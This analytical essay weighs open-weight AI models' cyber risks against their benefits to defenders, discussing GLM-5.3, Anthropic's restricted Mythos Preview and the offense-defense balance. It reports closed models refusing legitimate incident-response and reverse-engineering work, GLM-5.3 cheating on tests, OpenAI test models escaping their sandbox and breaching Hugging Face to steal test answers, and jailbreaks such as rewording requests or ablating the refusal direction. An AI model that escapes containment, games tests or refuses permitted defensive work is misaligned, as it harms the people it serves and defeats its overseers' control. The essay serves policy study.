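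GLM-5.3 had more difficulty with long attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it cheated. Cheating is a reason for caution about any benchmark score, including Z.ai's, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look more skilled than it is.

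Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do. But the safeguards probably don't matter much once the weights are public, except to people who rent the model from a careful host.

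The better argument for a large marginal risk is how much GLM-5.3 improved on earlier open models. Kimi K3, the best open model for hacking in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, ahead of GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported scores of below 28% for GLM-5.2 and 54% for GLM-5.3. Because different testers produced these scores, the sizes of the improvements are approximate. Still, Kimi K3 looks like one of the small additions in the ten-release example, while GLM-5.3 looks like a larger one. Anthropic had not given most criminals access to Mythos Preview, so it was the wrong comparison for them.

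### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about two months to seven, partly because researchers measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Open model | Lag | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | The model's release in June |
| Epoch AI, cyber | Cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October |
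| Epoch AI, general | Tests of many abilities | The best at each time | 4 months | Average since January |
| Raschka | Tests of many abilities | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Release of the weights, 4 November |
| Raschka | Tests of many abilities | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December |
| Raschka | Tests of many abilities | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3 December |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops.

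The same effect explains part of the longer cyber estimate. Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October, almost two months after GLM-5.3's weights were due. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the Epoch AI cyber index scores that Barry's estimate is based on. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, in April). The lag would have been about five months if counted up to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, well within AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

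The measured lag also varies by subject. On its general index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, so a company can come close to the best closed models overall and still be further behind at hacking. The reverse can happen if it trains specifically for hacking, as Z.ai did. The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Epoch AI's cyber scores include Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, while Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

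The useful number for defenders is the time between their own first access to an ability and its arrival in an open model, which AISI calls preparation time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai's two-week delay put the release of GLM-5.3's weights at 28 August, so the organisations that Anthropic had chosen got a little under five months. That isn't long when the median organisation takes 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. But this lag doesn't measure marginal risk, because an open model far behind the closed frontier may still be much better than what criminals had the day before.

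### What it costs to run one

Price also affects what a release adds, and AISI found the open models cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

Extra attempts are useful only if the model can sometimes succeed, and DeepSeek's attempts got less far into the network. AISI therefore also compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An attacker who repeats routine work against thousands of targets could benefit more from a 45-fold saving than from a model that is a few months ahead in skill.

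These prices are for renting. Anyone who wants to keep their requests hidden has to run the model privately, and Tse and colleagues are right that the largest models need a lot of hardware and expertise. This limits how many people can use the full GLM-5.3 in secret, but more people can run smaller versions. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) estimates that GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model that Z.ai released in late August, runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. A group called DealignAI soon published a copy that it says refuses nothing on a standard test of harmful requests. The hardware estimate does not measure how much of the larger model's hacking skill the smaller one keeps.

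Needing an expensive computer may well stop a bored teenager, but it is unlikely to stop an organised gang that expects to collect ransoms. Hardware costs also change from one release to the next, because developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models.

### Attacks on record

If GLM-5.3 made serious attacks much easier, evidence should eventually appear outside the laboratory. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Blanco writes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also suggested that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attacks would have accelerated but not become a different kind of danger.

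In what people began calling "Black October", researchers disclosed many critical vulnerabilities in popular software, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier argument but said he was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" had been the right word for what was coming, and he expected an expensive period of repair.

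The events of October are weak evidence for either side, and they don't show that anyone used an open model. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities could be good news, because defenders may have found and fixed them. Lambert points out that thieves robbed cryptocurrency exchanges long before they had AI.

The lack of attacks attributed to open models is also weaker evidence than it seems. A closed provider can search its records for abuse and publish what it finds. Nobody has such records for a model on a criminal's own machine, and investigators can seldom tell from a break-in which model was used to plan it. Public reports will therefore tend to name closed models even if criminals use both. In the worked example, the release caused 500 of 2,000 attacks, but investigators could not have identified which 500. The kind of acceleration Lambert describes is compatible with a large marginal risk.

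The recorded cases show that AI can carry out real intrusions, but they don't show what open release added. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, begins its list with a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025. AI did almost all the work in that campaign, and the attackers used Claude, a closed model. In July 2026, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a model under test found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. This was an accident, not a crime. In mid-August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

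In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), security analyst Adrian Sanabria finds good evidence that attackers use AI to write phishing messages, copy websites and run parts of an attack, but no increase in the use of zero-day vulnerabilities. He suggests that this may be because criminals want easy money and can still make it from flaws that are years old. Attackers do move to newer flaws when AI makes it easy. The attack on 395 organisations in late August used flaws that had been public for only four days, but the attackers still didn't need to discover any themselves.

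Tests of exploit-building are therefore an uncertain guide to crime. In Lee's Firefox experiment, for example, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in a vulnerable version of the browser. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but a criminal would still have to get the right people to visit the page and then make money from their files. An exploit is one step in that process, as Lambert observes, and perhaps not the hardest.

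Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, agrees that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but argues that a private AI agent could help with every task, from the first break-in to spreading through a network. One person could supervise several agents at once. On this view, open models mainly give criminals cheap labour that no provider is watching, and a model can supply that without matching the best closed models at writing exploits.

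Saxe was describing what could happen, while Sanabria was describing what he had seen so far. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the entire job for them. In Irregular's simulations in October, GLM-5.3 could do the entire job in three of 13 cases.

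## Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Security teams can download the same open models that criminals can. In the July 2026 open letter, Microsoft and the other signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect.

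In the statement that Anthropic published three days later, Dario Amodei answered that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He gave the example of biology, where he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

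The signatories were writing mainly about hacking, so both sides could be right about their own example. A recent case from Hugging Face, a model-sharing company that was one of the first to sign, also supported the signatories. Eight days before the letter, the company had described how an open model helped it investigate a break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems, in each of which a model receives a known software flaw and must write working attack code for it. OpenAI (2026) says that, to measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it uses in public products. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

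The test machines could reach the outside world only through a program that fetched software packages. The models found a zero-day vulnerability in that program and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. She reports that the models launched it from an unsecured service that a customer of another company, Modal Labs, had left open to the public.

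According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software, which let them run their own code on one of its machines. They took control of the machine, collected credentials, and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July. Most of the actions failed, but the models eventually reached the database that held the answers. They also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets.

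Hugging Face uses AI to sort its security alerts, and this system detected the attack by connecting several signals. Rob T. Lee, for the training organisation SANS, writes that each of the early probes had looked too minor to pass on to a person. The company then closed the two weaknesses, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. It had to rebuild so much because the models had left behind test code that investigators couldn't tell apart from real attack tools.

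For several days, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that the other was investigating the same attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack.

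### Why the closed models refused

Hugging Face wanted an AI model to read the log of the intruder's actions. It tried closed models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but its technical report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini quotes it.

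Hugging Face wrote that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A better filter would only partly solve this problem. A victim of an attack and a criminal who wants to reuse the attack code can both submit it and ask what it does, in identical words, so the provider has to know who is asking.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the attack timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the credentials in the log left its systems.

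*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan its own program, OpenWorker, for flaws. In November 2026, hobbyists who had been using AI agents to reverse engineer the software in their televisions and 3D printers also complained that the agents had begun to refuse. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, found no official ban on reverse engineering. Anthropic's documentation says that when a filter flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as cyber-related, Claude Code switches to an older model, Opus 4.8, for the rest of the session. OpenAI had locked some users' accounts.

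David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, concluded that American companies should not restrict tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to choose and test, before an attack happens, a model they can run themselves. It said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The case also gives only limited support to the claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, and the attackers included an OpenAI prototype more capable than any model the company had released. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to read the logs, and Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work more than it needed the most capable one.

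The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack's timeline as one part of a successful response that also included replacing credentials on a large scale and rebuilding machines from clean copies. Nobody has published an estimate of how much more damage the intruder would have done if Hugging Face had read the logs without AI.

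The attackers were closed models whose developer had relaxed their safeguards. The incident is therefore no evidence of how much criminals gain from open models, which has to be compared with how much defenders gain.

### Would verified access have been enough?

A provider could also solve the problem by checking who its customers are and relaxing the safeguards for genuine defenders. OpenAI has such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but Hugging Face joined it only after the attack. Hugging Face is a well-known company with its own security team, so it would probably have qualified earlier. With approval, it could have used a more capable model than GLM-5.2.

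However, the company would have had to apply before it knew it needed to, and to the right provider, because approval from OpenAI wouldn't have changed how Anthropic's models responded. Lee argues in his SANS post that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem reaches the same conclusion, but Lee helped write it, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason. His point about timing is still sound, because a company under attack can't wait for approval.

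Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that defenders can't risk having their accounts flagged during an incident. His company's business depends on open models, but a locked account would be just as serious for a company whose business doesn't.

Verified access also doesn't keep the data private. Hugging Face's logs contained working credentials, and using a hosted model would have meant sending them to an outside company. If Hugging Face had already been in OpenAI's scheme, it might have sent the credentials to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's models had stolen them.

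Smaller organisations might struggle with both solutions. A school may not have anyone to apply for verified access, and it is even less likely to have the hardware for a large open model. It could rent an open model from a host that doesn't filter such requests, but it would still have to send its logs to an outside company.

Verified access would therefore probably have prevented the refusals, but a model on the company's own machines solved both that problem and the privacy problem. A large company can reasonably prepare both options. This is a good argument for having some capable open models available, but it doesn't show that developers should publish every new model, because GLM-5.2 already existed and was sufficient.

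### When sharing favours defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, examine when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They start with what each side would have known anyway and how well it can use what it learns. For defenders to benefit, an effective remedy also has to exist, somebody needs the resources to find it, and it has to reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost.

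Software flaws often meet these conditions, since changing a few lines of code can remove a flaw completely and the internet can deliver the fix to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed the case for disclosure from computer security without checking whether the same conditions applied to AI. Some misuse has no comparable fix, such as phone calls in which a model imitates a voice well enough to fool the listener.

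A year earlier, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when both sides invest more. In their simple models of land invasions and software attacks, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools, so each side has the same chance p of finding any particular flaw. If everybody installs every fix immediately, attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which is 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. When p is 10%, that is 9 flaws. Better tools that raise p to 50% increase it to 25. If p reaches 99%, only about one usable flaw is left, because defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

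Fixes don't reach every machine, however. If a share u of machines never gets them, the average machine is exposed to 100 × p × [1 − p(1 − u)] flaws that attackers know about.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Every machine gets fixes | 5% never get them | 90% never get them |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 26 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 13 | 82 |
| 99% | 1 | 6 | 89 |

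When at least half the machines never get fixes, every improvement in the tools increases exposure, so giving both sides a better model helps attackers.

The example can also test the signatories' claim that defenders need comparable models. If every machine gets fixes, and attackers can find 90% of the flaws but defenders only 50%, attackers have 45 usable flaws (100 × 0.9 × 0.5). If defenders get equally good tools, this falls to 9. But if 90% of machines never get fixes, the same improvement only reduces the average number of usable flaws per machine from about 86 to 82.

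In theory, giving the better model only to defenders works best. If defenders find 90% of 100 flaws and attackers find only 50%, attackers have 5 usable flaws, compared with 9 when everybody has the better model. This is the reasoning behind programmes such as Project Glasswing. This approach requires the model to reach all the defenders who need it, and Hugging Face's experience shows that closed models don't always reach them.

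### A browser, a hospital and a virus

A web browser comes close to the table's first column. Its developers can often fix a flaw within days, and most copies update themselves. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April 2026 show how quickly a well-staffed team can remove old flaws. Nobody knows how many remain in Firefox, though, so it is hard to say whether giving everyone better tools would still increase the danger before reducing it. New code also keeps adding flaws. Even so, the signatories' case is strongest for software like this, provided the developers shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it.

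A hospital scanner or drug pump is closer to the last column. The manufacturer has to check that a fix won't endanger patients, and the hospital has to take the machine out of use to install it. An old machine may have no manufacturer left to write a fix. Hospitals can be slow to update even ordinary computers. Britain's National Audit Office found that the WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, although a fix was already available. A model that finds more flaws in a pump does little for a hospital that can't fix the ones already known. It would be more useful for helping staff find and disconnect machines that can be reached from the internet.

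People at risk from a virus can't quickly install a defence. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators first authorised it eleven months later, after trials, and most of the world waited longer. AI that speeds up the design would shorten a step that was already fast. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* uses the same example against the July letter, noting that many people would die before a vaccine arrived. It also says that the balance generally favours attackers, which is too broad, since the example is little evidence about browsers.

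Biological attackers also have slow physical work to do. AI help made no significant difference to the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The imbalance Amodei fears would arise only if future models removed much of that difficulty for attackers while trials, factories and deliveries still slowed defenders. The fear is reasonable, but nobody has shown that any current open model has this effect.

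The defenders are also different in biology. Vaccine makers and public health laboratories are more like the army in Swire's comparison than like a software maker's customers, because there are relatively few of them and a provider can check who they are. The provider could give them a powerful biology model without publishing the weights. The people who defend software include volunteers, small firms and school technicians all over the world, and open release reaches them much more easily than vetted access would.

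Amodei would test models before release to determine who benefits. These tests can measure how well a model builds an exploit or plans an experiment, but they can't measure how long hospitals take to install a fix. A government would need both kinds of evidence to judge a release.

A developer can also give defenders a head start before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Its two-week delay was long enough to find some browser flaws and ship fixes, but much too short for the many organisations that take more than a month to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards on Anthropic's behalf, accept that its abilities can also help defenders secure their systems.

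### What researchers can do with the weights

The signatories' other claim, that outsiders can examine open models, has more direct support. A hosted model usually gives researchers only its answers, and the provider may replace it before anyone has checked their results. Researchers who have the weights can inspect and change the model's internal calculations, and can repeat the experiment on the same model years later.

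In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues gave harmful and harmless requests to 13 open chat models and compared the numbers each model computed internally. In each model, one consistent difference between the two sets of numbers largely controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This helps explain why a little fine-tuning can undo a developer's safety training. It also gave anyone with the weights a cheap way to remove refusals without fine-tuning.

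Research on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to a harmful request, made a model more likely to comply. Some of the strings also worked on closed chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers told the companies before publishing, but a criminal with the same open models could have found the strings and kept them secret.

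These studies support the claim that openness helps outsiders find weaknesses, but only a closed provider can use the findings to protect every user at once. Research on open weights may therefore protect users of closed models before it protects anyone from misuse of open ones. Closed companies receive this benefit without publishing their own weights.

Much of this research also doesn't need the most capable models. Zou and colleagues calculated their strings on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and most of the tampering experiments used models of similar size or smaller. Researchers studying behaviour that appears only in the largest models have a stronger need for those weights. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish could let them work with the weights on secure machines, but it would then also choose who could criticise it.

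## Does keeping a model closed contain its capabilities?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, so that they could fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had anything similar. Critics soon argued that the restriction had failed because small open models could find the same flaws, but the experiments they cited support a narrower claim.

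### The restricted release

Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company limited the release largely because the model could combine flaws into complete attacks. VentureBeat reports that in a test on Firefox, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did so twice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

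The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, so it promised a head start rather than permanent containment.

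A 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Outsiders can't check the total, because most of the flaws stay secret until someone fixes them.

Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects suggests how reliable such numbers are. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. If the same share of the partners' 10,000 flaws were serious, the total would be about 6,200, but Anthropic doesn't say how much checking the partners had already done. Epoch AI adds that the extra spending may have contributed as much as the model to the surge in discoveries.

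Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October the company moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

### What the reproductions showed

*Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that the restriction controlled one model while the capability spread. It says the security firms AISLE and Vidoc got comparable results from open-weight models on the same codebases. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* made a similar point about "small open models". Both firms' own reports make weaker claims.

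AISLE's best-known test used a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. FreeBSD copied a credential from the network into a space with 96 free bytes without checking that it fitted. A credential could be 400 bytes long, so an attacker could overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by AISLE, the company founded by the paper's author, Fort. AISLE isolated an operating system function that contained an overflow flaw, explained where the function's data came from, and asked eight small models to look for flaws. All eight found the overflow, including six with open weights. Only one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Some prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. Fort acknowledges that the models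 didn't search a codebase, run any code or build a working exploit.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. When AISLE tested this, gpt-oss-120b correctly labelled the repaired code safe in all three runs, but three other open models labelled it vulnerable every time. Those three models' earlier success is therefore weak evidence that they could tell safe code from vulnerable code.

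Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both are closed models on general sale, so R Street is wrong to say that Vidoc used open models. Vidoc gave each model the file containing the flaw. The model split the file into pieces and examined them one at a time, looking at other files if necessary. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, an encryption library, in every run. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, and neither model fully reproduced two further cases. Vidoc didn't attempt the full FreeBSD exploit.

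Knowing which file contains a flaw saves a lot of the work of finding it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD cost about $20,000, although the run that found the famous flaw cost less than $50. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Even with the right file, models can miss a flaw if they get no hints. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six of the published flaws. The models found the target in 6 of 54 attempts. The open model, Kimi K2, failed in all 18 attempts, including three on the FreeBSD flaw that a model of the same name had found when AISLE gave it only the function containing the flaw. But the Kimi K2 tested here was the July 2025 version, and the model listed as Opus 4.7 has the identifier of Opus 4, from May 2025, so the experiment probably understates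 what models could do by spring 2026.

AISLE later searched a whole codebase. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that examines each file separately. It went through about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel in ten hours and returned hundreds of suspected flaws. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several new bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. However, the scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap but closed model. AISLE tested open models only on files it already knew contained a flaw.

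The security researcher clearbluejar came closer to testing the popular claim by running AISLE's scanner with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reports that neither model listed the known flaw among its findings on its first run. When the researcher repeated the work on the file containing the flaw, Google's Gemma found it in all 17 new scans, and gpt-oss-20b kept it as a finding in 11 of 14 new rounds of checking.

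False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the one clearbluejar was looking for. At that rate, scanning 35,000 files would produce about 21,000 findings. Having the model check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 findings to five. AISLE's kernel scan left only hundreds of findings, so the rate varies a lot with the model and the files.

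| Test of the FreeBSD flaw | Models | What they were given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first report | Eight small models, six of them open | The faulty function, with an explanation | All eight found it |
| Fort, follow-up | Three open models | The faulty file | Found in 6 of 9 runs |
| Vidoc Security | Two closed models | The faulty file | Found in 6 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | Kimi K2 (open) | The faulty files, without hints | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
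| clearbluejar | Two open models | About 50 files | Missed at first, usually found on repeat runs |

None of these tests produced a working attack. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes, well over the 304-byte limit, so the model split it across 15 requests. The small models suggested other ways around the limit, some of them plausible, but nobody tried them.

Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview stood out less at finding flaws than at building exploits. It found only one real vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort points out that OpenSSL's April security release credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one of the same five. He is promoting his company, but the credits are public, and he claims to match Mythos only at finding flaws. The restriction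 thus kept little bug-finding ability from the public, though it did keep Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits from most people until other developers caught up.

### Other routes past the restriction

Other developers can reach the same ability without taking anything from Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and Epoch AI estimates that it was two to three months ahead of the trend. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A computer can often check whether an exploit works, so a model can learn from its own successes without copying another model's answers. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later.

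Distillation trains one model on a large number of another model's answers, so it depends on access to that other model. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models, which Alibaba denied. Restricting a model to a few known organisations makes distillation much harder, because outsiders can't collect the answers and one of those organisations would be conspicuous if it collected too many. A model on general sale is easier to distil, but if its safeguards block requests for exploits, the copier gets few exploits to learn from.

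Someone who stole the weights would have the complete model, with no provider monitoring its use. The accidental publication of Claude Code's source in March shows that a company can leak files it meant to keep private, but weights are much larger than source code. A model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take up 2.8 terabytes. If a company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying the model out would take 32 days, giving the company time to notice. A thief with physical access to the storage, or with control of the limit, could copy it much faster.

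Unauthorized users got into Mythos Preview without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on the chat service Discord reached the model on the day it was announced by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but it still had access more than two weeks later, and a provider can't cut off intruders until it notices them.

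People can also misuse closed models on general sale by lying to them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was an authorised tester. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each objection by rewording the request. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing systems. His example is good evidence about models that anyone can rent, but the man would have had trouble getting access to a model offered only to selected organisations, as in Project Glasswing.

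### What the delay was worth

The best reply to Uren is that containment, even if it eventually fails, can give people time to make the repairs he recommends. GLM-5.3's weights were due on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Whether that was long enough depends on how soon the people who could fix each flaw learned about it.

Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The table adds the 87 days the median organisation takes to install a fix for a flaw under attack.

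| Flaw reported to the developer | Fix ready | Installed by half of organisations | Compared with 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 21 April | 17 July | 42 days early |
| 19 May | 2 June | 28 August | The same day |
| 1 July | 15 July | 10 October | 43 days late |

Developers therefore had to hear about a flaw by 19 May for half of the software's users to be safe in time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that were still unreported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, but the delay was too short for much open-source software. It was long enough for Firefox, whose developers fix flaws quickly and whose users mostly update within days.

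The delay also made publishing the fixes safer. Few attackers yet had a model that could quickly turn a fix into an exploit, so people who were slow to update had more time. This benefit was partial, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale and skilled attackers could still write exploits by hand.

Repairs can take much longer when the flaw is in the mathematics of a cryptographic standard, because everyone who uses the standard has to replace it. In July 2026 Mythos Preview helped find flaws in a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and in a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Anthropic shared both the prompts and the results. Willison (2026) noted that the results had no practical effect on current systems.

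Secrecy would matter more if a model found a similar flaw in a standard that people rely on, because the model's developer could withhold the method while users moved to another standard. But a second developer might find the flaw before everyone had moved. If the standard was used for encryption, the delay also couldn't protect messages that someone had already copied and stored.

### The defenders left outside

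Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. In a news-agency story, Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used this gap to justify GLM-5.3, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

Most outsiders still got some protection. A school that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw, even if the school has no access to the model. But a company that writes software, such as Cal.com, gets no such help with its own code. Pumfleet made this point when he complained that he couldn't prepare for a model he wasn't allowed to use.

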